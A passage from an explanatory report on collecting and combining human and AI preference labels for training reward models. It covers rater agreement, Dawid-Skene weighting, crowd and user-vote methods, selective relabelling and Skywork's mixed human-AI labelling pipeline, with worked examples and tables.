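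Gooding and Mansoor also checked which qualities each reward model had learned to recognize. They used SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows how closely each reward model's ranking of summaries matched the experts'. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

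| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on high-agreement comparisons learned most about factual consistency and less about whether a summary was coherent and covered the important points. This may be because raters tend to agree about obvious errors, while structure and relevance are harder to judge. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was instead weak on consistency, with a correlation of only 0.35, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1, a simple measure of shared words. The model trained on the random set had no comparable weakness, so the reward model that was most accurate on the test comparisons wasn't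 the best on every quality.

The second study concerns simulated robots instead of text. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) at Apple trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Raters watched two short videos of the figure and chose the one in which it performed the task better. They could also call it a tie or say they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

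After the first round of judgements, the researchers trained three reward models per task, one on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on 100 randomly selected pairs and one on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. They then scored the resulting policies on a scale where 1 means performing as well as a policy trained on the task's true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
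|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs gave better results than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the small difference for running was within a standard deviation. Only 173 pairs were usable, so 27 appeared in both the highest- and lowest-agreement groups. This overlap makes the two groups more alike and may hide part of the effect of agreement.

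Other results from the same study also suggest that agreement is a poor guide to how useful a label is. Over ten rounds of judgements, agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, as the figure's movements became easier to tell apart. Yet the human labels became less useful relative to labels from a program that always chose the video with the higher true reward. Policies trained on human labels did better than those trained on the program's labels on all three tasks in the first round, but worse on all three after the last. For standing, they scored 0.61, compared with 0.96 for policies trained on the program's labels.

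Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels did better at first because people could call two almost random movements a tie, whereas the program always labelled one as better. A tie label trains the reward model to give both movements similar scores. This is another reason to keep comparisons that have no clear winner, although the evidence comes from robot movements, which have a measurable goal and for which differences in taste matter much less than for text.

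### An equal-budget test for language models

These five studies help a developer who already has several judgements per comparison. None of them tests single labels on many comparisons against majority labels on fewer, with the total number of judgements held fixed, so they don't show whether the extra judgements per comparison are worth paying for.

| Study | What the training sets had in common | What differed |
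|---|---|---|
| *Diverging Preferences* | The comparisons and judgements | Whether a vote combined the judgements |
| Fang and colleagues | The comparisons and judgements | Soft or majority labels |
| Ali and colleagues | The original ratings | How ratings became labels, and probably the amount of data |
| Gooding and Mansoor | 2,000 comparisons each | Mainly the level of agreement |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 100 pairs each, with 50 raters per pair | The level of agreement |

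Participants in the robot study gave about 280,000 judgements. In each round, 50 raters judged each of 200 pairs per task, giving 10,000 judgements, from which the researchers used 100 labels. The same number of judgements could have provided single labels for 10,000 pairs.

The two sets of AI-generated labels in *Judging with Confidence* come closer to an equal-budget test, but they were used with different training methods. Researchers could run a cleaner test with existing human judgements from MultiPref, which has four on each of 10,461 comparisons. They could hold back 2,461 comparisons for testing and train each reward model on a budget of 8,000 judgements. One model would get one randomly chosen judgement on each of the remaining 8,000 comparisons. Others would get three judgements on each of about 2,667 of them, combined as majority labels, soft labels or separate examples.

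If two models picked different winners in a fifth of the 2,461 test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be at most about 0.9 percentage points. The test could then detect a difference of 2 points but not one of half a point. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random selections of comparisons, because the result of a single run could be due to a lucky selection.

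Statistical theory favours single labels here, since they cover three times as many comparisons and new comparisons cost nothing extra in this test. But a language model has already learned a great deal about good writing before it sees any preference labels, so thousands of extra comparisons may teach it less than the theory assumes. The experiment should also test the reward models in reinforcement learning, with the penalty tuned separately for each one, so that larger margins alone don't decide the result.

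## Weighting raters and repeating only some labels

Most labelling schemes give every rater's judgement the same weight and collect about the same number of judgements on every comparison. A developer could instead give more weight to careful raters and collect extra judgements only on the comparisons that need them.

### How the Dawid-Skene method weights raters

To test raters with hidden questions, a developer needs to know the answers. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works without known answers, by estimating the answers and the raters' reliability together:

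1. Label each comparison with the majority's choice.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often they match the labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 34. Ana is outvoted on 18, and Ben and Carla are outvoted on 24 each.

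Ana therefore matches the majority 82% of the time, and Ben and Carla 76% each. These rates give odds of being right of about 4.6 to 1 for Ana and 3.2 to 1 for each of the others. When Ben and Carla both disagree with Ana, their odds multiply to about 10 to 1, so the method gives Ana a 31% chance of being right.

The new labels are probabilities, so Ana gets 0.31 of a point for each of those 18 comparisons when the method re-estimates reliability. The estimates fall to 78% for Ana and 70% for the others. The gap keeps widening, and by the sixth round of relabelling Ana's vote slightly outweighs the other two combined. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Carla.

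| Outvoted rater | Comparisons | Chance that this rater is right, first round | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 31% | 80% |
| Ben | 24 | 18% | 10% |
| Carla | 24 | 18% | 10% |

Ana agrees with each of the others on 58 comparisons, while Ben and Carla agree with each other on only 52, hardly more than chance. If all three are trying to find the same right answer, the method can use this difference to identify Ana as the most accurate rater.

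If the final estimates are correct, majority labels are right 79% of the time and weighted labels 90%. But the weighted label is always Ana's choice, so the developer could have got the same labels from Ana alone with a third of the judgements. In this example, the other two raters help only to estimate Ana's accuracy. The developer would need far more than 100 shared comparisons to be confident of that estimate, because with 100, a measured agreement rate of 52% has a standard error of 5 points.

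The full method estimates how often each rater picks the left-hand response when it is better and, separately, how often they pick the right-hand response when that is better. This exposes a rater who nearly always clicks on the left. The developer needs an ID for each rater and enough comparisons judged by several raters, but not every rater has to judge every comparison.

### When a minority looks unreliable

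The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every comparison has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. If some raters consistently have different preferences from the rest, the method treats those preferences as errors.

Suppose seven raters like short answers and three like detailed ones. In half of the comparisons, the two responses differ only in length, and each rater chooses the length they prefer. In the other half, one response contains a factual error, and each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the response without it.

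The three raters who like detail match the estimated labels on about 90% of the factual comparisons and none of the length comparisons, or 45% overall. Because the method estimates their accuracy as slightly worse than chance, it counts their votes as weak evidence for the opposite response, even on the factual comparisons, where they are as accurate as anyone else. If seven raters liked detail and three liked brevity, it would make the same mistake about the three who like brevity.

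Equal votes would also favour the short answers, but they would record that 30% of raters disagreed. A developer can reduce the problem by estimating reliability separately for factual comparisons and matters of taste. Removing raters carries a similar risk, since it gives them a weight of zero. In PluriHarms, removing the inconsistent raters shifted the labels towards greater harm.

### Weighted votes from simulated crowds

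Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested whether weighted labels lead to better policies than majority labels. They used the Spectral Meta-Learner, a relative of the Dawid-Skene method. It calculates the weights in one step from a table of how closely each pair of raters' votes move together. Under ideal conditions, a rater's weight is proportional to how far their accuracy is above 50%. Ana would get a weight of 40 and Ben and Carla 10 each, so Ana would still outvote the two of them together.

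The raters in this study were computer programs that compared short clips of simulated robots. The researchers made the programs err at different rates, mostly between 15% and 40%, roughly the range that an earlier study found in people. They created 100 random crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15.

Weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds. The advantage was usually less than 4 percentage points and was larger when raters differed more in reliability. In nearly all crowds, weighted labels were also more accurate than the best single rater.

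Chhan and colleagues then trained policies for three robots with labels from two crowds of 15. In one crowd, weighting reduced the label error by about 4 points, and the policies performed better on all three robots. On two of them, they did nearly as well as policies trained on perfect labels. In the other, the two schemes produced similar labels, and weighting helped much less. The researchers believe small improvements add up because the policy and the reward model learn together, so better early labels also improve the behaviour that raters see later.

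They also tested raters who wanted different things. Of 15 simulated raters, 11 wanted a one-legged robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. For a robot early in training, the weights fell into two groups separated at about zero. A weight below zero turns a rater's vote into evidence for the other option, as with the three raters who liked detail.

The developer can use this pattern as a warning and label the two groups' preferences separately. In a crowd of 150, a clustering program grouped the raters by their weights, and labelling each group separately gave an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. But after more training, the robot's faster runs also tended to have higher jumps, so the two groups chose the same clips and the weights no longer separated them.

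This approach gets better labels from judgements the developer has already paid for, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed, because every rater has to judge every comparison. The minority was also unusually easy to find, since its members all wanted exactly the same thing. People who like detail may differ over how much they want and on which subjects.

### Estimating a user's attention from single votes

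The Dawid-Skene method can't use votes from a chatbot's users, because normally only one user judges each comparison. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose getting around this by generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads both should usually prefer the stronger model's response, while a user who clicks at random will choose each model half the time.

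In their model, a user's chance of choosing the stronger model's response is

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. After 50 votes, each of these shares has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, which is enough to distinguish most random clickers from fully attentive users but not to rank everyone precisely.

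An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users. The votes alone don't determine μ, because a 60% share could come from an attentive user when μ is 60% or from a mostly inattentive one when μ is 100%. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons that staff or language experts label carefully.

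They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. An existing reward model chose the response when a simulated user paid attention, and otherwise the choice was random. They trained a language model with DPO on all the votes, then on votes from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness, and then on votes from users selected by their true attentiveness. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the untrained model's.

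| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Highest estimated attentiveness | Selected by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter helped when the two models differed in quality. It had no effect when one model wrote both responses, because attentive and careless users then split their votes in the same way. If the quality gap is very large, though, DPO can learn less, because the rejected response is much worse than the chosen one. Using a weaker model also means that some users have to read its answers.

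This method saves all the cost of repeated judgements and most of the cost of paid raters. But the simulated users behaved just as the method assumes, and every attentive user had the same taste. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, a careful reader who prefers brevity might choose its answers 60% of the time, and the filter would classify that user as a random clicker. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, but users with the same kinds of prompts can still have different tastes.

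### Asking for another opinion only when it matters

A developer can get majority labels with fewer judgements without estimating anyone's reliability. Two raters judge each comparison, and a third judges it only if they disagree. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so the labels are the same as if three raters had judged every comparison. If the first two agree 72% of the time, this takes 2.28 judgements per comparison on average instead of 3. With 50,000 judgements, the developer could label about 21,900 comparisons instead of 16,700.

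The rule works less well with soft labels. If 80% of people prefer A, the average soft label would be 83%, because no further labels are collected when the first two raters agree, even if later raters would have disagreed. All-labels training avoids this bias, because 80% of the individual votes across many such comparisons would still go to A.

The developer could also let a model choose which item to have judged next. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method for choosing between labelling a new item and relabelling an old one, with the aim of training an accurate classifier from as few labels as possible. It is designed for raters who make mistakes, which another label may correct.

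A reward model may give response A a 50% chance of being preferred to response B because it was trained on too few similar comparisons, or because people are divided. Collecting more judgements reduces the uncertainty if the model lacks data, but mainly confirms the split if people are divided. A developer who always buys more judgements where the reward model is least certain could therefore spend much of the budget on comparisons where people are evenly divided.

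*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses a model with a separate output for each rater, so it can predict that two people will answer differently. The combined uncertainty of these outputs determines what to label next. Wang and Plank report results on two datasets comparable to training on all the labels, with 70% less spending on labelling. The approach treats differences between raters as information rather than error, but it needs enough judgements from each person to train that person's output. Neither this study nor *ActiveLab* used comparisons of AI responses, so the savings may not carry over to reward models. Reward models that predict a range of scores could also help choose comparisons, although the ones tested so far miss most of the comparisons people disagree on.

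### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

A more drastic way to save human effort is to let AI systems label most comparisons. The company Skywork AI did this with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million of them to train eight reward models (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*).

Fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months. They usually produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, which implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The researchers among the raters weren't paid extra for this work.

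Before a rater saw a comparison, an AI system wrote notes on the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good response should contain. The raters checked facts with a search engine and could consult AI systems, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

The team used these human labels to direct the AI judges:

1. It trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
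2. For each human-labelled comparison that the reward model got wrong, it found up to eight similar comparisons without verified labels. It found fewer if the reward model was right, depending on how confident it was.
3. Several AI judges labelled the new comparisons after seeing similar ones that people had already labelled.

After eight rounds, the team processed the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human raters. It mostly kept existing labels that matched its reward models' predictions and sent many of the doubtful ones to the AI judges.

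To check the AI judges, Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled the human-labelled comparisons in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

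The original labels came from people who had AI tools and detailed guidelines, so this test favours methods that resemble that process. It doesn't show that guided AI judges identify what people want better than people do.

The figures also show how a developer might divide comparisons between people and AI judges. Suppose there are 5,000 objective comparisons and 5,000 subjective ones, but the developer can afford only 5,000 human judgements. If people without AI tools label the subjective comparisons and unguided AI judges label the objective ones, about 75.5% of the labels will match the reference labels. The opposite division gives 72%, because AI judges are further behind people on subjective comparisons than on objective ones.

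Skywork's team did the reverse and gave its raters objective, uncontroversial comparisons first. The team found many of the other comparisons too ambiguous to label and discarded any that the rater couldn't decide. This makes sense if the aim is a clean set of labels to guide the AI judges. But it has a similar effect to consensus filtering, and the researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences.

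They also tested how much the raters' working conditions mattered. Reward models started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. Adding the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and the full process with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2. The raters labelled different comparisons under each condition, and this difference alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. The full process's 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain this way. Giving one rater better tools may therefore improve a label more than adding a second rater without them, although the study didn't test having several raters label the same comparison.

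The researchers assume that a human label costs $0.50, a guided AI label $0.05 and an automatic check $0.01. They suggest spending half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks. However, the guided AI labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and 1 million automatic checks.

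Unlike the studies of weighted raters, this one used real human judgements for both training and testing. The team's main 8-billion-parameter reward model matched 81.2% of a separate set of human preferences, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The result supports the whole process, including the careful human labels and the very large amount of AI-labelled data, so it doesn't show how many human labels a developer could safely replace.

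### Estimating disagreement without more raters

A developer with an old dataset of single labels may not be able to go back to the raters. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how divided people would be by sampling ten judgements of each comparison from Meta's Llama-3 70B model. A ten-to-zero vote gives a value of 1, eight to two gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. They subtracted this value from the reward margin inside the usual loss, much as Meta did for Llama 2 with its raters' strength of preference.

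This differs from training on a soft label, where an even split gives a label of 50% and pushes the two scores towards being equal. Here an even split gives the ordinary loss for a single label, which pushes towards a larger margin. The value also doesn't depend on which response the AI system preferred. If the human rater chose A but nine of the ten AI judgements favoured B, the value is 0.8, and training pushes harder towards A.

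The researchers tested the method on 150 comparisons, 25 from each of six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged the estimates. For the 106 comparisons whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these averages rose from 0.572 to 0.626. For the 44 with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799.

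The gain on prompts with several acceptable answers is small for a test of this size, since a correlation of 0.572 over 106 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.07. Testing both models on the same comparisons makes the estimate of the difference more precise, but the researchers don't report its uncertainty. The three people were also predicting other people's preferences, so the test measures agreement with their predictions, not with real votes.

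The method requires only computing time, but it assumes that variation in one AI system's answers reflects disagreement among people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. They also compared their model with one they had downloaded, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. Training two more reward models in the same way would show whether the estimates of disagreement caused the gain. One would have no added value, and the other would have the same value for every comparison.
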